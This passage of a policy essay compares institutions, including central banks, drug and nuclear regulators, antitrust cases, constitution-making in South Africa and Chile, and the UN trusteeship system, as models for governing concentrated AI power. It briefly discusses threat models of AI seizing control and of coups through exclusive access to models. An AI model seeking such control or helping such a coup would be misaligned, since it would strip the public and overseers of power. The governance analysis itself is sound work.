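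A government could face the same temptation with AI. It might promise to halt any model that fails a safety test, then waive the rule when a model fails and a foreign competitor is close behind. Companies that expect a waiver have little reason to change what they build.

Several rules protect the US Federal Reserve from political pressure. Its board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the president may remove them only "for cause". One term ends every two years, so a president would appoint just two governors in four years if none left early, but many do. The Fed pays its costs from its own income, mainly interest on bonds, so Congress can't punish it by cutting its budget. Its main goals are stable prices and high employment, and outsiders can check both against monthly figures. An AI regulator would struggle to find a goal as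 easy to measure.

Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen OECD countries and found higher and more variable inflation where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little difference in growth or unemployment.

The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation. Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank and strongly favours independence, describes Adam Posen's objection from the 1990s that a society that dislikes inflation may choose both an independent bank and policies that keep prices stable. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows that countries with more effective governments have lower inflation, so good government could be another common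 cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also questions how researchers turned legal texts into independence scores.

Attempts to isolate the effect of central bank independence on inflation have given mixed results. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) modelled 60 countries from 1998 to 2010. In its main estimate, legal independence in every year up to 2008 raised inflation in 2010 by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50. Typical inflation was about 4%, so the interval includes both increases and decreases large enough to matter.

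*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) compares 89 reforms between 1968 and 2023 with countries that had not yet reformed. Inflation was about a quarter less variable five to nine years after a reform. The reforming countries started with higher inflation (12.8% against 8.8%). The study adjusts for this but can't rule out that some of the improvement would have come anyway. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) also finds a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. If an AI regulator took as long to earn credibility, it would have to be set up years before it was needed.

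Politicians can also get around a central bank's independence by choosing a loyal governor. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. The laws protecting central banks grew stronger over this period, but appointments didn't become less political. Where a bank had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to shield its governor were associated with more political appointments. The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or had an IMF support programme, so outside pressure may help.

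Investors' reactions help protect central banks from political pressure, but they might not protect an AI regulator. Nagel describes Bundesbank research on President Trump's attacks on the Fed since early 2025. It found that US share prices and the dollar fell when the pressure rose. If a president weakened an AI regulator, share prices might well rise, because AI companies could release their products sooner.

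### Safety regulators and the burden of proof

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. This approach seems to suit AI, since AI companies hold most of the evidence. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants AI developers to carry the same burden, with independent testers checking their claims.

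The best-known success of drug licensing was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. A company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Under a 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe in late 1961. Congress then ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs work.

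This caution slowed the FDA's reviews. In the 1980s a typical review took more than two years, and AIDS activists protested that patients were dying while they waited. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the reviews, and in return the FDA aims to meet deadlines, usually ten months for a standard drug. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA staff challenged their data.

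Fees may also bring the agency too close to the companies it judges. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had rejected the main evidence that it worked and the eleventh was unsure. A congressional inquiry later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to avoid this problem. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs. The new commission was cautious and slow. NuScale, for example, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received its final certification in 2023. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, but such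 accidents are too rare for this to show how much the commission contributed. Delay can also harm people if power companies burn coal in the meantime.

The Regulatory Review adds that many nuclear firms relied on the commission for so long that they lost the training and habits needed to analyse risks themselves. AI companies could likewise come to treat a licence as a substitute for their own judgement.

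The main gap in using licences to govern power shifts is that regulators assess whether a product is dangerous, but not how powerful its owner is becoming. A company with a safe model that could do most office jobs would deserve its licence. A rule that applied at the point of sale, as drug approval does, would also miss a company that kept its best model for internal research. Nuclear law is a better precedent because a firm needs permission before it builds or runs a reactor.

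### How competition authorities broke up monopolies

Competition authorities deal with the owner's power directly, but their cases take years.

| Company | Government sued | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Split into 34 companies in 1911 | 5 years |
| AT&T | 1974 | Gave up its local phone networks in 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | 1998 | Avoided a break-up on appeal, then settled in 2001 | 3½ years |
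| Google (search) | 2020 | Trial judge limited exclusive deals and ordered some data sharing in 2025 | 5 years |
| Meta | 2020 | Won at trial in 2025 | 5 years |

Splitting Standard Oil did little at first to disperse control. Each shareholder received a stake in all the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of each. Many of the companies kept to their old territories instead of competing, and his fortune grew as their share prices rose.

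The AT&T break-up changed incentives more, because it separated different types of business. AT&T owned the local lines that most calls had to use, so it could put rival long-distance companies at a disadvantage. In 1984 seven regional companies took over those lines. They had no long-distance business to favour, and the settlement required them to connect every carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to little more than half in a decade. Most of the regional companies later merged, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005. The equivalent for AI might be to separate cloud computing from model development, so that cloud companies would have no models of their own to favour.

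In the Google and Meta cases, the market changed during the litigation. The Google judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The Meta judge held that the government had to prove a current monopoly, and competition from TikTok made that much harder than it would have been in 2020.

American law forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but allows it to win one with a better product. A company that pulled ahead only by automating its research might therefore have broken no competition law.

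The European Union has tried to avoid both problems. Its Digital Markets Act sets duties for the largest platforms in advance, so officials don't have to prove a monopoly first. The duties took effect in March 2024, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The fines were small for companies of that size, but the cases took about a year instead of five. A similar law could give an AI company extra duties once it passed a set share of the world's computing power.

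### Heads, money, deadlines and lawsuits

The agencies differ most in what happens if they do nothing. In the table, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) represents the competition authorities, though it shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

| | Federal Reserve | NRC | FDA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Seven governors | Five commissioners | One commissioner | Five commissioners |
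| Main source of money | Own income | Industry fees | Congress and industry fees | Congress and merger fees |
| Can the president dismiss its heads at will? | No | Almost certainly, since June 2026 | Yes | Yes, since June 2026 |
| If it does nothing | Interest rates stay the same | The reactor can't run | The drug can't go on sale | The merger goes ahead |

An agency with one head can decide faster than one with a board, but a president can change it with a single appointment. Staggered terms make a board slower to change.

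Independent funding protects an agency less than it seems to. Kornbluh cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model for an AI agency. The bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need an annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 its acting head, whom the president had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

Deadlines work best when missing one has an automatic consequence. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages. Any waste without a standard by May 1990 could no longer go into landfill, so industry had a strong reason to want the standards finished. The EPA, which had missed earlier deadlines, issued the last group on time. Kornbluh wants similar defaults for AI. Under the drug law of 1938, by contrast, a drug was approved automatically if the regulator missed its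 deadline, and a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey would have let thalidomide through.

Kornbluh would also let members of the public sue to enforce AI rules, as American environmental laws do. This helps when an agency won't act, but federal courts normally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. Someone who fears that an AI company is gaining too much political influence probably can't show one, unlike someone who lives beside a polluted river. She would let state attorneys general enforce federal rules too, which helps because the president can't dismiss them.

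### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the ABA Journal, he gave no cause, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him. The Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing companies as executive power, and an AI regulator would need most of these powers.

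On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection by 5–4. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history, because it saw the Fed as the successor to a national bank that the first Congress had set up and whose directors answered only to private shareholders. An AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor, so it is unlikely to qualify for the same exception.

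The exception is still under pressure. The case arose because Trump tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, but did not decide whether the allegations were sufficient cause. *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (Tucker and Wiseman, 2026) reports that in August the White House gave her until the 26th to answer largely the same allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cook v. Trump* lists her lawsuit as ongoing.

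The ruling strictly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar rules, and The Regulatory Review treats the NRC's independence as already over. The White House had tightened its control of the NRC before the ruling. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports the first dismissal of a commissioner since the agency began work in 1975. The dismissal followed an executive order that criticized the agency for failing to approve commercial reactors. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* says the White House now reviews all the agency's draft rules and has moved some of its authority to the Department of Energy. That department promotes nuclear power, so the change partly reverses the 1974 separation of nuclear regulation from promotion.

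Agency policy may also swing more sharply between administrations, as the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo expects in WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. An AI company that disliked a rule could then stall and hope for a friendlier president.

Congress can still limit a president's control in some ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority on boards where both parties have seats, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. These rules can only stop an agency from acting. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, the board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 and couldn't decide cases. A president who opposed AI regulation could likewise stop an AI commission from making decisions by dismissing enough members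 to leave it without a quorum.

Dismissing commissioners would help a president less if large models were prohibited by default. Suppose a large model needed a licence, and a licence needed four votes on a five-member commission. If the president dismissed two members who opposed a model, the remaining three couldn't approve it, and he would need the Senate to confirm replacements. If models were legal unless the commission objected, the same dismissals would let the model through. But requiring four votes for a licence would also let a president hold up a company he disliked by keeping seats vacant, while its competitors kept using models that already had licences.

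### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new American agency with five members. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, calls the details tentative. The commission would publish a report on AI's dangers within 90 days, investigate companies, require regular disclosures from them, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI and whether AI companies should fund it.

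Sunstein thinks the commission should ideally be independent, but doubts that Congress could now make it so. He suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce this promise, and a president would be most tempted to break it when the commission was about to stop something he wanted.

After the ruling, any power that Congress gives the commission largely goes to the president. He could, for example, have it threaten an emergency order against a company unless the company gave him privileged access to its best model. Such exclusive access is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The commission would easily pass Rost's test of corrigibility, since the president could replace its members, but he might be the person it needed to restrain. Sunstein says that courts should "probably" be able to review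 emergency orders, and that review seems essential if the commission isn't independent.

The other design choices could make up for part of the loss. Congress could write the main duties into the law, set defaults that protect the public if the commission misses a deadline, and let states sue to enforce these provisions. Sunstein's notes include none of these measures. If AI companies do pay for the commission, a levy fixed by law would be safer than the FDA's system, in which the agency renegotiates fees and deadlines with industry every five years.

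The proposal also concerns dangers more than power. Sunstein would generally have the commission weigh costs and benefits before making a rule, but it is hard to put a dollar value on workers' lost leverage or a company's growing hold over ministries. Congress could at least tell the commission to track both. The commission's powers to demand disclosures would suit that work well, since disclosures could show, for instance, whether one company's research was speeding up faster than other companies'.

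### Whether an agency could keep up with AI

Agencies have acted within days or weeks when they already had the legal power, staff and information they needed. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates twice between scheduled meetings in March 2020. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the manufacturer applied.

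Ordinary decisions are much slower. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.7-fold during a ten-month drug review and about 390-fold during a five-year competition case. If models were released as often as Google released them in autumn 2026, a full review of each one would soon create a long queue.

A regulator could instead license the company, keep inspectors on site, and require new permission only for a large jump in capability or computing power. Checks on ordinary releases could then be brief, and the regulator could halt a dangerous training run with an emergency order. This would need far more staff than the government's AI testing centre has. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

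Even then, a new commission would start slowly. Congress would have to pass the law, the Senate would have to confirm the members, and the members would have to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more. The 90 days Sunstein allows for a first report would begin only once the commission existed.

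## The record of bodies that managed transfers of political power

Regulators work within an existing political order. A few bodies have had the harder job of transferring power from some people to others, through a new constitution or independence from a colonial ruler. Their record is directly relevant to AI because it shows what persuades people to give up power and what happens when nobody can force them to.

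### South Africa's two constitutions

Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority ran the state and denied the black majority the vote. By 1990 the government commanded the army and police but couldn't end the unrest or the foreign sanctions, and the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, couldn't overthrow it. Multiparty talks began in December 1991 and nearly collapsed over who should write a new constitution. The government wanted to settle the text in the talks, where its consent was essential. The ANC, which expected to win any fair election, held that only elected representatives had the right to write it.

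South Africa's negotiators reached a two-stage compromise in November 1993. They wrote an interim constitution, under which all adults could vote in an election in April 1994. The new parliament then had two years to write the final constitution. But its text had to comply with 34 principles that the negotiators had already agreed, and it would have no legal force until a new Constitutional Court certified that it complied.

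The interim constitution also gave the losing side several guarantees. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to a share of cabinet posts, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The governing National Party won 82 seats, so F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. The power-sharing was due to end in 1999. Other clauses protected property and civil servants' pensions and provided for an amnesty for political crimes.

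These guarantees were aimed at people who could have wrecked the transfer. They gave a general who feared prison or an official who feared losing his pension less reason to resist, while still letting the majority take control of the government. Time limits made the power-sharing easier for the ANC to accept.

The voting rules also gave both sides a reason to bargain. The two houses of parliament sat together to write the final constitution and needed a two-thirds majority, or 327 of 490 votes. The ANC had 312, so it needed votes from other parties. Its opponents had a reason to bargain because, if the talks failed, the ANC could try a referendum, which needed 60%, and it had won almost 63% of the vote in 1994.

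In May 1996 the assembly adopted a text with 86% support. Five parties and 84 other groups and individuals lodged objections. The Constitutional Court of South Africa, in *The Constitutional Court's first ruling*, describes the hearing as probably the largest in the country's legal history. In September the judges unanimously refused to certify the text. The text mostly complied with the principles, but it was too easy to amend, didn't secure the independence of watchdogs such as the Auditor-General, and gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution did. The Inkatha Freedom Party had boycotted the drafting, but it could still argue in court for stronger provinces. The assembly amended the text, and the judges approved it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996).

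The Heritage Portal points out that this was odd for a new democracy, since unelected judges were testing an elected assembly's work against principles written by unelected negotiators. The ANC accepted the ruling anyway, perhaps because the defects were easy to fix and defying the court would have broken the bargain that brought the party to power.

The guarantees left most wealth with the white minority after political power changed hands, and South Africa is still one of the most unequal countries in the world. A settlement over AI could also leave wealth concentrated if it secured the cooperation of AI companies' owners by promising never to take any of their gains.

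### Chile's two rejected drafts

Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote Chile's constitution in 1980. After mass protests in 2019, the main parties let voters decide whether to replace it, and 78% voted to do so. But in September 2022, 62% rejected the proposed draft. In December 2023, 55% rejected another, according to International IDEA's *Chile* (2023).

Voters rarely reject a new constitution. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez report in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* that about 96% of referendums on a new constitution succeed. But many attempts to write one never reach a vote. In *How do constitution-making processes fail?*, Verdugo and García-Huidobro (2023) cite an estimate that around half of all attempts produce no new constitution. They add that scholars mostly study the attempts that do produce one, such as South Africa's.

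The two Chilean drafts came from different processes. *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century* (Heiss and Suárez-Cao, 2024) describes how a convention of 155 people wrote the 2022 draft from scratch. The convention had equal numbers of men and women, 17 seats for indigenous peoples, and many members from outside the political parties. For the 2023 draft, party leaders chose a process closer to the South African model. They agreed on 12 foundations in advance. Congress then appointed 24 experts to write a draft and a 14-member committee to settle disputes over proposed clauses. An elected council could change the experts' draft.

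In both processes, one side had enough seats to approve clauses alone. The convention required a two-thirds vote, and the left held about 71% of its seats. The council required three-fifths, and the right won 34 of the 50 main seats. The experts, who came from both sides, had agreed on their draft, but the council's majority rewrote much of it. A supermajority rule protects a minority only if the minority is large enough to block proposals, as the ANC's opponents were.

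Heiss and Suárez-Cao point to turnout as another explanation for the defeat of Chile's 2022 draft constitution. Voting was voluntary in 2020, so the 78% of voters who wanted a new constitution made up only about 40% of the electorate. Voting on the 2022 draft was compulsory, and turnout reached 86%. The convention's members therefore needed approval from a much larger group of voters than the one that had elected them. This can't explain the 2023 defeat, because voting was also compulsory when the council was elected. *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile* (Soto 2023) suggests that defeat was due to fatigue, a lack of political consensus and a wider rejection of the political elite.

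In *Chile's Failed Constitution*, Alemán and Navia blame the defeat of the 2022 draft on a radical text, amateurish drafters and an unpopular president, Gabriel Boric. In *Chile's Constitutional Chaos*, Piscopo and Siavelis (2023) put more weight on illiberal forces. Verdugo and García-Huidobro doubt that misinformation could explain such a large defeat with such high turnout, and suspect there were several causes.

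Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested whether the content of Chile's draft constitution turned voters against it. During the 2022 campaign, they showed survey respondents four pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked them to choose one from each pair. The constitutions varied at random on four points: whether Chile was one nation or several, whether it kept its Senate, who paid for pensions, and whether nature took priority over property. On average, the draft's version of these clauses didn't make a constitution less popular, and publicly funded pensions made it more popular. Support for the government was a much better predictor of how people planned to vote.

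This is good evidence that those four clauses didn't cause the draft's defeat, but it had 388 articles, and others may have. Support for the draft correlated with support for the government, but people who liked Boric may have liked the text for the same reasons. In 2023 Boric was still unpopular and his allies opposed the new draft, so people voting in protest against him would have voted for it, but it lost. One-sided drafting fits both defeats better, although two votes in one country aren't enough to establish the cause.

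### The United Nations' trust territories

The Trusteeship Council, which the United Nations Charter created in 1945, supervised the seven countries that governed 11 territories. Ten of the territories had been German colonies before the First World War, and the other was Italian Somaliland. The Council had equal numbers of members that governed territories and members that didn't.

The Council had three main tools. The ruling country had to answer a detailed questionnaire each year. Inhabitants could send petitions, and some travelled to New York to speak. The Council also sent missions to the territories, usually every three years. In 1954 a mission suggested that Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, could be independent within 20 to 25 years. Britain rejected the idea of a timetable. Julius Nyerere, the independence leader, put his case to the Council in 1955, and Tanganyika became independent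 in 1961. But neighbouring Uganda and Kenya, which the Council did not supervise, became independent in 1962 and 1963, so the Council probably sped up Tanganyika's independence only a little.

Somaliland had a deadline from the start. The United Nations gave Italy ten years, beginning in 1950, and the territory became independent on schedule.

The UN Trusteeship Council could expose a ruling country's conduct but not stop it. In 1954 people in the Marshall Islands, then run by the United States, petitioned for an end to American nuclear tests after fallout made some islanders ill. The tests continued until 1958. South Africa refused to put South West Africa under trusteeship and ruled it until 1990, when it became independent as Namibia. The Council suspended its work in November 1994, a month after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent.

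The trusteeship system rested on a colonial assumption that the inhabitants of trust territories needed a foreign guardian until they were ready to govern themselves. Governments negotiated the terms without the inhabitants' consent. In 1961 voters in the British Cameroons could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not to form their own state. If a leading AI company or country claimed to hold its power in trust for humanity, the arrangement would have the same flaw unless the rest of humanity could decide when the trust ended.

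### Using these mechanisms for AI

The settlement that ended apartheid in South Africa worked because the side gaining power needed the consent of the side losing it. A company or government with a large lead in AI might need nothing from the people losing power. Institutions for governing this shift would then have to take effect while those people still had leverage.

Interim rules let parties start before they agree on everything, which suits a technology whose effects are hard to predict. They also favour whoever gains strength in the meantime. Unlike the United States in Intelsat, a country whose lead in AI kept growing could stall until nobody could make it sign a permanent agreement. An interim AI agreement therefore needs to specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline for a permanent one, and that outcome has to be worse for the leader than for everyone else.

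**Agreeing on principles before details** may be the most useful of these ideas, because companies and countries can bargain more fairly before they know who will be ahead. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes starting with a general treaty and adding protocols later. But the principles must be precise enough to apply. South Africa's principles required "special majorities" for changing the constitution, so judges could tell that the first draft did not comply. A principle that no AI system may carry out an order that a court has ruled illegal would be harder to evade than one requiring "meaningful human control" over armies, which would be much easier to satisfy on paper.

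A neutral certifier needs to understand what it is certifying. The eleven judges who certified South Africa's constitution could read the whole text, but nobody can read an AI model that way. A certifier could more easily judge documents about who controls AI, such as a company's voting rules or an army's rules for using automated weapons. It would also need a rule that nothing takes effect without its approval. The South African constitution had no force until the court approved it, whereas a company can use a model internally without anyone's approval unless a law forbids it.

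The expiry date on Italy's administration of Somaliland worked because Italy had lost the war and owed its role there to the United Nations. A company that controlled the best AI might ignore the expiry date on its licence. It would be more likely to comply if it depended on something others could withhold, such as regular deliveries of chips.

Ratification gives the public a veto, but the veto's effect depends on what happens after a "no" vote. When Chileans rejected a draft constitution, they kept the one they had. If voters rejected an AI treaty, the balance of power would keep changing without one, so a "no" would mostly help whoever was ahead in AI. Temporary limits on AI development could stay in force until voters approved something better, but anyone who liked those limits would have a reason to sabotage every new draft.

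### A convention on the intelligence explosion

MacAskill combines several of these ideas in Forethought's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, as dramatically as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within months or years. He proposes that the United States promise now to pause when this period begins, and that it hold a convention during the pause.

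A panel of experts would decide when to trigger the convention, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Ideally, the panel would wait until politicians took the matter seriously and AI could help with the deliberations. It would also have to act before AI posed a serious risk of seizing control, and while other countries could still pressure the United States, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment.

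The United States would then stop frontier AI development for one month. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, allowed others to verify this, and didn't try to steal models. MacAskill has mainly China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would draft treaties on about ten topics, including:

- limits on further AI development, and who may have superintelligent systems
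- new weapons and surveillance technology
- ownership of resources in space and the oceans
- how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police
- how people would keep economic power once nobody needed their labour
- what rights, if any, digital minds should have.

The delegates could extend the month if they needed more time. MacAskill argues that a fixed starting point would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians and campaigners could prepare for. He expects the United States to keep the final say, since he thinks it would reject a more equal arrangement. It might still agree to a pause, because a convention would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack its data centres.

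The month in MacAskill's plan is very short, and would give ten topics three days each. The South African negotiators took almost two years to agree on an interim constitution, and Heiss and Suárez-Cao think even a year was too rushed for Chile's convention. MacAskill answers that people would do much of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for constitutions. In that case, the advance work matters more than the month itself. He considers writing substantive rules as soon as possible the most compelling alternative to his plan, but thinks those rules would be written without AI's help and with a less clear view of what was coming.

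The trigger could also fail. MacAskill admits that the convention helps mainly if the explosion takes months or a few years. If it took weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, although the pause could be set to start automatically. A commenter on his note warns that governments might neglect the harm from gradual progress while waiting for an explosion that never came, or that a benchmark might set off the convention too early. The experts could easily disagree, since a panel could have read the mixed evidence from Google DeepMind in late 2026 as a reason to trigger the convention or to wait. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never trigger it.

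*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on such a moment. It proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while people keep using current AI applications that are safe. But this would require the leading countries to give up far more than a month.

Enforcement is the bigger problem. MacAskill acknowledges the objection that the treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to keep its word, or that the delegates could agree to move further development into an international project, which would give other countries some control. The first reply relies on goodwill. The second is better, but the convention gives other countries no vote they could use to insist on such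 a project. They would have to get it by threatening to withhold chips or equipment, which they could already do before the convention.

It is also unclear whether the likely delegates would want to attend. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that in mid-2026 China and 28 other countries founded their own AI organisation, while the United States relied on executive power and companies' plans, without a treaty. Forethought itself says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work, and it doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

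Under the plan, AI companies could also resume development when the month-long pause ended, while the treaties waited for approval. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and other countries have their own procedures. South Africa, by contrast, had an interim constitution in force while its court reviewed the final one. The pause could instead last until the main treaties took effect, with a few simple limits agreed beforehand in case they never did. However, the United States would be much less likely to promise that than a one-month pause.

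## Public funds and shared ownership of AI wealth

Several proposals would give the public a share of AI companies' wealth, much as Alaska and Norway share their oil money. This could pay people whose work AI replaces, which a treaty setting rules for whoever controls AI doesn't do. Whether sharing the wealth would also give the public any power depends largely on who votes the shares and who can stop the payments.

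### Alaska's yearly dividend

Oil companies owe Alaska royalties because the state owns much of the land they drill on. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of this income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it around the world. The fund was worth a little over $80 billion in 2025. The state can't spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, but the legislature can spend the earnings with a simple majority vote. The governor appoints all six trustees of the corporation that manages the investments.

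Since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. A formula in state law ties it to the fund's average earnings over five years. In 1999 the legislature asked voters whether the state could use some of the earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no.

That vote held politicians back only for a while. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, regardless of the formula. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full dividends, but the legislature refused to fund them. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

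Alaskans kept their dividend mainly because politicians feared losing elections over it. The dividend depended on voters' existing power and added little to it. Voters don't choose the fund's trustees, and the state supreme court left them with no right to any particular sum.

A regular income could still give people some leverage over employers by making it easier to refuse a bad job. Critics of cash payments fear that people would stop working altogether. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), using a national household survey from 1977 to 2014. They compared Alaska after its dividend began with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that resembled Alaska before the dividend. They repeated the exercise for states that had no dividend to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

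The share of Alaskans with jobs differed from the synthetic state's by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs for others.

The study had only about five years of data from before the dividend, and Alaska's oil boom makes it hard to match with other states. The dividend is also far too small to live on. The study is good evidence that modest payments don't cause large numbers of people to stop working, but it can't show how people would respond to an income that replaced their wages, or whether their spending would still create jobs if AI did the extra work.

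### Norway's fund and its votes

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, after some deductions. It also owns stakes in oilfields and two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The net revenue goes into a fund that invests only abroad and was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025. The finance ministry sets the fund's investment rules, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments.

Norway's parliament uses the fund to cover the part of the budget that other revenue doesn't, rather than paying residents a dividend. Under a guideline from 2001, withdrawals should average 4% of the fund's value a year, which was the expected return after inflation. Politicians lowered the figure to 3% in 2017 and exceeded it during the pandemic. No law requires them to follow the guideline, but it has lasted because the main parties support it. At 3%, a $2 trillion fund provides $60 billion a year,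 or nearly $11,000 in public spending for each of 5.6 million residents.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at company meetings, but it can't hold more than 10% of any company's votes. In November 2025 it voted its 1.1% stake in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour. Norwegians benefit when Tesla's shares rise, but have almost no say in how Musk runs the company.

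### The Windfall Clause

Alaska and Norway obtained the money for their public funds through law and ownership, whereas proposals for sharing AI wealth have mostly relied on companies to contribute voluntarily. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a contract promising to give away part of any extremely large future profits. A company might agree because it would probably never have to pay, and signing could improve its reputation.

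In their example, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

If world output is $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion, more than almost any company has ever earned in a year. A company with profits of $1.2 trillion would owe about $11 billion, or $1.30 for each person in the world. If its profits doubled to $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $251 billion, or $30 per person. So unless the rates were much higher, a company could make the largest profits in history and still owe little under the clause.

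The clause also gives the public no votes. A court would have to enforce the contract just when the company had become powerful enough to resist, and the company might avoid payment by moving profits to a business that hadn't signed. No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause.

### Three offers in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the first to offer the public company shares instead of future profits. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a July report that he wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign wealth fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own contribution at 1–5% and says the company had discussed it with White House officials for over a year. Altman wanted the fund to resemble Alaska's, so that it could pay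 Americans directly. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call the plan preliminary and expect it to need congressional approval.

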